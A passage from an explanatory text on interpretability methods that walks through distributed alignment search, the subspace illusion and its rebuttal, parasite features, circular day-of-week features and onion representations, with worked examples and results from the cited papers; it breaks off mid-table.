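and answers true if they add up to more than 1.8. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Importing *p* should make the answer true. The base gives the neurons the values −0.34 and 0.94, and the source gives them 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers false. But the neurons are just *p* and *q* rotated by 20 degrees. If a researcher undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, the neurons take the values 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers true.

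In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS learns it.

1. Choose a layer and a number *k*, the size of the subspace that should hold the variable.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both activation vectors by an orthogonal matrix *R* (a rotation, possibly with a reflection).
3. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
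4. Rotate back and let the network finish its computation.
5. Compare its output with the algorithm's answer under the same intervention, adjust *R* by gradient descent, and repeat with other pairs.

With *d* neurons in the layer, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^\top \begin{bmatrix} (R\,h_{\text{source}})_{1 \ldots k} \\ (R\,h_{\text{base}})_{k+1 \ldots d} \end{bmatrix}$$

The loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives a high probability to the algorithm's answer. The network's weights never change. A second variable gets its own block of coordinates and can take its value from a second source. After training, the researcher should measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out pairs, since *R* can overfit.

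Plain DAS requires a researcher to try different values of *k* by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to mix in, and training moves the boundary between swapped and unswapped coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS more generally, with any learnable invertible function in place of the rotation and a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. (A later section applies non-linear functions to the same equality task.)

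### What DAS found

The three-layer network in the equality experiment answered perfectly. Each object was a random vector, and the test objects were new to the network. With 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable, the IIA was as follows.

| Hypothesised variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Best alignment without a learned rotation, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100% | 57% | 50% | 73% |
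| First equality only | 90% | 56% | 50% | 64% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% | 50% |

Chance is about 50%. The two equalities are therefore present in layer 1, but they are spread across neurons so that swapping whole neurons does not isolate them. By layer 2 they are mostly gone, perhaps because the network has begun to combine them into the answer.

These results are the best of three training runs and were measured on the training pairs, so they probably overstate the method's accuracy a little. Overfitting doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the search for the first object's identity was selected and measured the same way and stayed at chance. The size of the subspaces also calls for caution, since two subspaces of eight dimensions fill a 16-neuron layer completely, but two dimensions per variable already gave 97%, and one gave 88%.

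A subspace could pass this test by storing the objects themselves, leaving later layers to compare them. To check, the researchers kept the learned subspace for the first equality fixed and trained a second rotation inside it to look for the identity of the first object. The IIA was 50% to 51%, which suggests that the network keeps only the relation between the objects.

The same check gave the opposite result in a language model. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer model, to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", but a negation reverses the direction. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentence contains a negation. In layer 9, with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable, the IIA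 was again 100%, while the best alignment to single neurons reached 51%. But the researchers also found the identities of the two words inside the entailment subspace, with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace holds the pair of words, from which the rest of the model can compute the relation. A perfect IIA can therefore occur both when a subspace encodes the relation itself, as in the equality network, and when it encodes the inputs needed to compute that relation, as in BERT.

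They also ran DAS on untrained networks, which perform at chance on the equality task. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks. It could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because a large random network contains many accidental mechanisms for DAS to search through. These findings are reassuring about the 16-neuron result but less so about language models, whose layers have thousands of neurons.

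### The subspace illusion

DAS looks for a subspace that changes the output in the right way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a subspace can be one the network doesn't use. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

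The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could change the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input's effect to the output.

Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. Patching only the first unit gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Patching only the second changes nothing, since it is 0 on both inputs. Now patch along the diagonal between them, the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The rule for a single direction of length 1 is

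$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

The base is (1, 0, 1) and the source is (5, 0, 5), so the patched activation is (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit. The disconnected unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch writes half of that difference into the dormant unit, where it affects the output.

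A transformer's MLPs have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden activations, then projects them down to 768 numbers and adds those to the residual stream. The hidden layer therefore has a *nullspace* of at least 2,304 dimensions, in which changes don't affect the MLP's output. Activations in the nullspace can still vary with the information the MLP reads.

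Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the indirect object task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers that read their position signal, but earlier work had found that it contributes little. They trained one DAS direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it, then tested both on sentences with new names and templates. They also patched only the part of each direction that later computation can read, which meant removing the nullspace component in the MLP and keeping what the three name movers can read in the residual stream.

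| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream at that token | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect when its unreadable part is removed, while the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Allowing the subspace 100 dimensions made the illusion only a little stronger. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction with an even larger effect, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

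They expect the same in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. This would also help explain Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME can edit a fact in layers that don't store it. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits by changing a single direction in the MLP's activations. Without the nullspace part of that direction, the edits had almost no effect.

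### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a real representation can lie partly in the nullspace, because earlier layers determine how the activations vary, later weights determine which of that variation matters, and the two need not match.

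They try to show that even the third unit in the toy network fails the test, although it plainly carries the signal. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a nullspace part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with only the readable part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction loses 80% of its effect.

This result depends on the length of the vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the readable part to that length makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would increase the loss, but calculating the patched output gives no loss. The diagonal direction also passes the test, because a network with one output has only one readable direction. The toy network is therefore too small for the test to distinguish a used direction from an unused one. GPT-2's MLP has 768 readable dimensions,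 so a direction can fail the test there.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. The MLP direction flips only 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% right on the task. They say they routinely see much higher scores when DAS succeeds, such as about 85% for Alpaca on a simple reasoning task, and they read 4% as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the logit difference can fall by a large fraction when the probabilities barely change. For example, it falls by about half if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argue that several components contribute to the position signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by half matters even if it can't flip the answer alone.

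In the factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, which many directions could do, and that the direction probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The two groups mostly agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-position experiment, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They also tested the attention heads of layer 8, where a direction inside any single head scored 0%. Heads 6 and 10 together, the layer's two S-inhibition heads, scored below 20%, and adding more heads raised the score. For this variable at least, a single head is too small a unit to search, even with a learned direction.

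They disagree about what a direction that works only under intervention does when the model runs normally. The toy network can be described in rotated coordinates in which the diagonal carries the signal, and Makelov and colleagues accept that they have no general definition of the true explanation. They think it unlikely that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the name position and normally cancel, since this would have to happen in nearly every MLP along the way, even with random weights. Those are good reasons to distrust the MLP direction, but a component in the nullspace is not enough by itself.

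### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) define a *parasite feature* as a variable that an alignment map builds by linking two directions that are causally independent in the model. One is a *discriminative* direction, which separates the inputs by some property, such as the gender of the subject. The other is a *steering* direction, which changes the output, for example from a singular verb to a plural one. The discriminative direction need not lie in the nullspace, since it may carry information that the model uses for something else, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary text. Makelov and colleagues' illusion is the special case in which the discriminative direction is disconnected and the steering direction is dormant.

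A linear alignment map can create this link because it can read from one direction and write to another. If the map is an invertible matrix Φ and the researcher swaps its first coordinate, the intervention is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,w$$

where *r* is the first row of Φ and *w* is the first column of its inverse. For a rotation, *r* and *w* are the same vector. For other invertible matrices, they only need to satisfy *r* · *w* = 1. Suppose that gender and number lie along perpendicular directions *g* and *n* of length 1. The map can then choose

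$$r = g, \qquad w = g + \lambda n$$

Any difference in gender between source and base now moves the activation along the number direction, multiplied by *λ*.

In an example with invented values, masculine subjects have gender readings between −1.1 and −0.9, and feminine subjects between 0.9 and 1.1. Every sentence has a number reading of −2, and the model produces a singular verb below −1 and a plural verb above 1. Typical masculine and feminine subjects differ by 2 in gender reading, so with *λ* = 3, patching from a feminine subject into a masculine one raises the number reading by 2 · 3 = 6, from −2 to 4, and the verb becomes plural. Two masculine subjects differ by at most 0.2, so patching between them changes the number reading by at most 0.6, and the verb stays singular.

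The theorem in *Parasite Features* states when such a *λ* exists. There must be a discriminative direction and a steering direction, they must not be parallel, and

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}} > \frac{\text{max} + \text{threshold}}{2 \cdot \text{separation}}$$

The gap is the smallest distance between any activation's steering reading and the threshold (1 in the example). The spread is the largest difference within a class along the discriminative direction (0.2). The right side uses the largest steering reading (2), the steering threshold (1) and each class's minimum distance from zero along the discriminative direction (0.9). In the example, the left side is 5 and the right side is 1.67, so any *λ* between 1.67 and 5 works. Rotations can also produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions, because they can't amplify the signal in this way.

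The inequality does not test whether the model connects gender to verb number. Swapping a value with itself changes nothing, so a perfect match also requires the network to give the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, a limit that matters for the experiment below.

Sutter and colleagues tested a rule that a competent model of English would not follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" takes "is", and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". They used Pythia-1B, which handles real subject-verb agreement well. They rotated the activation at the subject, applied an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and swapped one of them. On held-out sentences, subject gender strongly controlled the number of the verb across layers. A plain rotation had a weaker and less consistent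 effect.

The unpatched model still uses singular verbs after "the woman", so it doesn't fully implement the rule. The experiment shows control under intervention, which is also what researchers usually take as evidence for a feature. That is harmless for an absurd rule nobody would believe, but risky for a plausible hypothesis, and Sutter and colleagues think the carry is an example.

### Checks that can catch one

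Testing on held-out pairs can reveal that a map has memorised its training examples, but the gender map passed that test. A better check is to train the same kind of map on rules that the model clearly doesn't follow. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. In this model, the map with two linear coordinates could use the carry to change the answer by 10, as the addition algorithm requires, although rotations couldn't. But when Sutter and colleagues trained this kind of map to change the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9 instead, it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Success with 10 is therefore little evidence that the model uses this carry.

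Another check is to look at where ordinary inputs lie in the learned subspace. Sutter and colleagues moved activations across its two coordinates and recorded how the output changed at each point. For real subject–verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the gender rule and the carry, inputs differed along one diagonal, but the output changed along the perpendicular one. In those two cases, the intervention moved activations in a direction along which ordinary inputs didn't differ.

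Deleting the subspace tests whether the model depends on it. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two carry coordinates, accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of coordinates gave an average accuracy of 99.12%. The model barely depends on the carry coordinates, although other components might have compensated, as the backup heads do. The model could still represent a carry elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly.

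Researchers can also trace which components write to a subspace and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads write to their residual stream direction, which closely matches the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive (a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for unrelated directions). Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch at that token. This helps against dormant pathways in MLPs but doesn't prevent parasite features, which Sutter and colleagues found in the residual stream. Checking for unusual activations can also miss parasite features, because they can move an activation to a value that the model produces on other inputs.

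Some hypotheses are also harder than others to satisfy with a fixed steering direction. Changing the carry from 1 to 0 always lowers the answer by 10, so one direction is enough. In the equality task, importing "false" for the first equality should make the answer the opposite of the second equality's truth value. A direction that pushes the network towards one answer would be wrong in half of these cases, so it couldn't produce the 100% accuracy that DAS reached in layer 1.

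## Days of the week on a circle and other curved features

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find an eight-dimensional subspace, but it doesn't show whether that subspace holds one variable or several smaller ones. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to tell the difference. It also reports that some language models place the days of the week on a circle, which takes up two dimensions, so a single direction can't serve as the mediator.

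### When several dimensions form one feature

Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if a researcher can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, *a* and *b*, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The feature is **separable**, which means that the parts vary independently: *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*). The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
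- The feature is a **mixture**, which means that on some inputs only one part is active. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own direction.

A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift splits it into two independent parts, or into two parts of which one is inactive most of the time. Seven days spaced evenly around a circle come close to this. Whichever way the axes point, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are not independent. A straight line can pass through at most two of the seven points, so neither coordinate is inactive on more than two days.

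Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations (mutual information is zero when two quantities are independent). The *mixture index* is the largest share of activations that fall in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Both scores describe only how activations are distributed, so they can't show whether the model uses the feature.

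### Finding circles with sparse autoencoders

Training discourages a sparse autoencoder from using several directions at once, so Engels and colleagues expected the autoencoder to represent a two-dimensional feature with many directions in the same plane, each closely matching a few of the feature's points. They grouped directions with high cosine similarity, reconstructed the model's activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes.

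This revealed circles for days and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and a circle for the years of the 20th century in GPT-2. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups on a combination of the two scores, but Engels and colleagues had already picked them out by eye. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how autoencoders divide up such curves. Ideally, a small fixed group of features would span the curve's subspace and fire together at every point on it. At the other extreme, each feature would fire on only one stretch of the curve. Five types of autoencoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B fell between the two and spread each curve over many partly redundant features. Among the features for years, some responded to the last digit and others to the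 decade. Changing just one of these features will probably push the activation off the curve.

This is a problem for grouping by cosine similarity, since tiles from different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on nine features, three each for days, colours and temperature. Cosine similarity failed to recover the three groups. The clearest separation came from how often features fire together and from an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

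$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it isn't, *h*<sub>i</sub> accounts for how often it fires, and *J*<sub>ij</sub> measures its direct link to feature *j*. Two features can belong to the same group if *J* is strongly positive, meaning they fire together, or strongly negative, meaning they exclude each other, as neighbouring tiles may. The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. A test on nine features is small, however, and Bhalla and colleagues consider grouping features after training to be an unreliable workaround.

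The alternative is to group features during training. A *group sparse autoencoder* penalises the length of each group of entries, treated as a vector, instead of each entry separately. Suppose two entries, which can be negative, are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. A common penalty, |*f*₁| + |*f*₂|, is 1 where the circle crosses an axis but 1.41 halfway between the axes, so it favours some points over others. The group penalty, √(*f*₁² + *f*₂²), is 1 everywhere on the circle. Researchers still have to choose the group size.

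### Intervening on the circle

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Seven days and seven intervals give 49 prompts, and the same design for months gives 144. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly even though it also has the circles, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

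The intervention changes the day at its own token, for instance from Monday to Thursday:

1. Collect the activations at the day's token and keep the five directions in which they vary most.
2. Within these, fit two weighted sums that put day number *α* at the point (cos 2π*α*/7, sin 2π*α*/7).
3. Set these two coordinates to Thursday's point, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts.

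If *A* is the matrix that computes the two coordinates, *A*⁺ its pseudoinverse and *h̄* the average activation, the new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = \bar h + A^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(\alpha_{\text{new}}) - A\bar h\big)$$

Engels and colleagues ran 294 such interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months, and measured the logit difference between the old answer and the new one. In early layers, setting the two coordinates had almost the same effect as replacing the token's whole activation. Setting the two coordinates usually worked better than replacing all five directions and leaving the rest unchanged. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

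In step 3, Engels and colleagues remove any other trace of the day because backup circuits might otherwise interfere. The experiment therefore shows that the circle is enough for the model to work out the answer, but not how much the model relies on the circle when other traces are present.

In layer 8 of Mistral, the circle that the autoencoder found without labels worked nearly as well as one fitted with labels. The average logit difference was −2.01 with the autoencoder's circle and −2.58 with the fitted one, where a more negative number means a stronger shift to the new answer. The same two circles had different effects in layer 6, where the autoencoder's still worked (−2.32) but the fitted one had almost no effect (0.03).

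They also set the coordinates to points inside and outside the circle, at radii from 0 to 2. The answers suggest that Mistral reads the day from the angle. The angle can also fall between days, since the activation for "very late on Monday" is closer to Tuesday and the one for "very early on Monday" is closer to Sunday.

### Why a straight line can fail

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle with Monday at (1, 0), each day is 360/7 degrees, or about 51, past the one before. Thursday is then at about 154 degrees, or (−0.90, 0.43). Replacing both of Monday's coordinates with Thursday's gives Thursday. Replacing only the horizontal one gives (−0.90, 0), which is at 180 degrees, halfway between Thursday and Friday. The two coordinates make up one variable, so a researcher has to change them together.

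Moving gradually from one day to another causes a different problem. The point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), and its distance from the centre is

$$r = \sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.22^2} \approx 0.22$$

On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between two days *k* steps apart is cos(π*k*/7) from the centre, which is 0.90 for neighbours, 0.62 for two steps and 0.22 for three. Halfway along the line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is therefore far from every real day. Its angle is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but other information in the activation could easily obscure such a weak signal. The angle also changes unevenly along the line. Tuesday and Wednesday are the nearest days for only 29% of the straight line, compared with 67% of the arc.

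Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the layer 28 activations of all prompts with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. With *u* as the position along the curve and *s* as the function that turns a position into an activation, the two routes are

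$$h_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad h_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

Both routes start and end at the same activations and differ only in between. Along the curve, probability moved from each day to the next. Along the line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

Wurgaft and colleagues then fitted another curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities and measured how far the outputs strayed from it on each route:

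| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The problem also arises with open curves, such as those for letters and ages. The reverse experiment started from a path through ordinary outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The search didn't use the fitted activation curve, yet the activations it found followed that curve more closely than a straight line did (*R*² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays, and 0.47 versus 0.24 for ages).

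The method also works in two dimensions. In one task, the model read a random walk over a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curved surface to its activations. Changing one coordinate on the surface moved the model's apparent position along one side of the grid and hardly changed its position along the other.

They propose using such coordinates as the units of causal analysis, in response to Mueller and colleagues' search for the right mediator. Fitting the surface to natural activations would limit which mediators a researcher can propose. But they knew the order of the days and the layout of the grid in advance, and they have so far steered only the model's answers, not an intermediate variable such as the carry.

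### Off-distribution activations

The point halfway between Monday and Thursday is an *off-distribution activation*, which an intervention can produce but ordinary inputs would not. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that various common interventions produce such activations. They are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if they trigger a mechanism that the model never normally uses, such as the dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' toy network.

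Nobody yet knows how often pernicious divergence occurs, because there is no general method for recognising it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers have no ground truth for which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. The earlier paper's partial remedy is to train interventions to stay close to natural activations. This reduces both kinds of divergence, but so far only in a few simple settings.

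A cheaper approach is to flag unusual activations. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) fits a normal distribution to a component's ordinary activations, with mean *μ* and covariance Σ, and computes the patched activation's Mahalanobis distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

By default, it flags activations with *D* above 2. It classifies a flagged component as pernicious if patching it changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference. But the size of an effect doesn't show which mechanism caused it, and a genuine mediator should also have a large effect.

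The distance *D* is misleading for a circle. Seven days evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 have their mean at the centre and a variance of 0.5 in each direction, so every day has a *D* of 1.41. The point halfway along the straight line between Monday and Thursday has a *D* of 0.31, so it would count as more typical than any real day under this check, even though the model may never produce it.

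Measures of overall similarity can also fail to detect that an activation has left the circle. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions on Gemma 3 kept activations close to the originals, with cosine similarities above 0.99 and lengths within about 10%. But if the circle has radius 1 inside an activation of length 20, moving from Monday to the halfway point still leaves a cosine similarity of 0.999. The paper's stronger argument is that interventions at different token positions moved the activations by similar amounts, but only those at one position produced the effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

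Researchers can also choose mediators whose values can be safely recombined. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) searches for subspaces with little mutual information between them, on the grounds that values from different inputs can then be combined more or less freely. By that standard, the two coordinates of a circle belong in the same subspace. Even natural-looking activations are no guarantee, as Sutter and colleagues' parasite features show.

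### Base-10 addition behind the circle

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. A model that represents the months on a circle could instead move halfway around it.

They used DAS to follow the calculation at the prompt's final token. Just before the layer 18 MLP, the month and the interval were each in a subspace that passed interchange tests more than 95% of the time. After that layer, the answer's subspace passed 100% of the time. But they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at this token until layers 22 to 25, so the model apparently calculates the answer before placing it on a circle.

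Patching between tasks supports this account. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and such patches worked about as often as the model normally answers questions about months correctly. For weekdays and hours, they worked at least 40% of the time. In the other direction, copying from the August question into an addition prompt tended to produce 14. Across month questions, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month.

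The model still uses circles for the sum, but their periods suit decimal numbers. A circle with period *T* puts the sum *n* at an angle of 360 · *n*/*T* degrees, and Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March and would share a point on a circle of 12 months, but the circle with period 10 puts them at 108 and 180 degrees. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, which fits the strange errors of exactly 100.

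Much of this computation happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer 18 MLP. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero lowered it only to 86%. Feucht and colleagues could also steer the answers by changing the positions on the circles, but they had to multiply the normal radius by ten. Such activations are probably off-distribution, so the patches between tasks, which copy values the model produced, are better evidence.

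The month circle can still be a mediator. Feucht and colleagues found circles both at the month's token, where Engels and colleagues had intervened, and in late layers, where Wurgaft and colleagues steered the answers. Information about the month can pass through the circle at the month's token even if the model does the addition with a different representation. A successful intervention on that circle therefore shows where the model represents the month, but not how it calculates the answer.

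At layer 18, "the answer month" works as a macro-variable for some outputs but not others, as was the case with total cholesterol. The sums 3 and 15 are interchangeable when the model has to name a month, but patching them into an addition prompt gives different numbers. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and questions that count forwards, and they haven't worked out how the model turns 14 into February.

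### Features coded by magnitude

The circle of days is curved, but it lies in a plane. Two weighted sums give a day's coordinates in that plane, and a researcher can replace those coordinates without changing anything outside it. Engels and colleagues therefore consider the circle linear in that it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. A feature is non-linear in a stronger sense if no fixed subspace isolates it.

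In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found such features in gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of network that reads one token at a time and stores its memory in a single vector. The networks read up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and had to repeat them in order.

The smallest networks give each token the same direction at every position and mark the position by magnitude. The number 372 works in a similar way. It stores three digits in one dimension, and changing the 7 to a 5 means subtracting 20. Replacing the whole number would change all three digits, and there is no second axis to rotate towards. In simplified form, the network's memory is

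$$h = s_1 e(t_1) + s_2 e(t_2) + s_3 e(t_3) + \dots$$

where *e*(*t*) is the vector for token *t* and the scales *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ shrink quickly. Let *P* be the projection onto any subspace. Then

$$Ph = s_1 Pe(t_1) + s_2 Pe(t_2) + s_3 Pe(t_3) + \dots$$

No projection *P* can keep the second token and remove the first, because the projection contains information about every position if *Pe*(*t*) differs between tokens, and about none if it is the same for all tokens. The network instead outputs the token with the largest magnitude, subtracts it, and then reads the next largest. Csordás and colleagues call representations that are read this way *onion representations*.

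They compared three hypotheses. Two of them used a variant of DAS to look for a subspace for each token or for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third used a learned scale *s*<sub>j</sub> for each position to replace one token with another:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + s_j\,\big(e(t_{\text{new}}) - e(t_{\text{old}})\big)$$

The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended sequence:

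| Neurons in the network | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Small networks may use magnitude because they lack space for a separate direction for each symbol in each position. Thirty symbols in nine positions would need 270 distinguishable directions, and the second-smallest network has only 64 dimensions. With magnitudes, it needs to distinguish only 30 directions, each at different scales.

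The onion intervention also works on the large networks, which have a separate subspace for each token. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention's learned scales can imitate the way those networks store a sequence, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network codes position by magnitude. Other findings support magnitude coding in the small networks. The subspace interventions fail, the gates that let in new tokens close gradually and all together, and a separately trained decoder can recover the sequence only if it removes the tokens one by one.

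Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers can also learn onion representations, because language models must fit a very large number of features into a comparatively small residual stream, but they didn't test this.

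## Unrestricted non-linear maps and untrained networks

A rotation cannot isolate a variable that a network encodes by magnitude, so finding one requires a more flexible alignment map. The definition of causal abstraction permits this because the map must be invertible but need not be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for its task using an invertible map. In the paper's experiments, flexible maps also reached high scores on untrained networks with random weights.

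### The theorem

The theorem states that when a network and an algorithm solve the same task, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention on the network has exactly the effect the algorithm predicts. The theorem requires five assumptions.

1. The inputs are countable, which means that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts are countable because each is a finite string of tokens. Vectors of real numbers are not.
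2. Every layer keeps the inputs distinct, so no two inputs produce exactly the same activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some activation at that layer makes the network prefer that answer to all others.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own neuron, in layers that follow the algorithm's order, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
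5. The network solves the task.

The assumption about distinct inputs sounds demanding, but Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy it with probability 1. Two inputs can only collide if a randomly drawn weight takes one exact value, and a draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of doing so. There are only countably many pairs of inputs, so the total probability of a collision is still zero. (The proof ignores rounding in real computers.)

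Reachability can fail in a language model because the last layer computes scores for a large vocabulary from a much shorter vector. In practice, though, models seem able to produce all their tokens.

### How the proof works

An alignment map could describe one layer of an addition network with two coordinates. Because each addition problem produces a different activation in that layer, the map can set both coordinates to a number unique to the problem, such as (1, 1) for 13 + 8 and (2, 2) for 11 + 2. Either coordinate then identifies the problem, so a lookup table can recover the carry, or anything else about the problem, from that coordinate alone.

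To import the carry from 11 + 2 into 13 + 8, a researcher swaps the first coordinate and gets (2, 1). No sum produces this pair, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation. The proof uses one that makes the network output 11, the answer that the algorithm predicts. Such an activation exists because every possible output is produced by some activation. Slightly different activations give the same answer, so each swapped pair can have its own, which keeps the map invertible.

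The same construction works for a different algorithm. Suppose the hypothesised variable is the first number instead of the carry. A second map translates the same pairs into activations with other outputs:

| Swapped pair | Output if the variable is the carry | Output if the variable is the first number |
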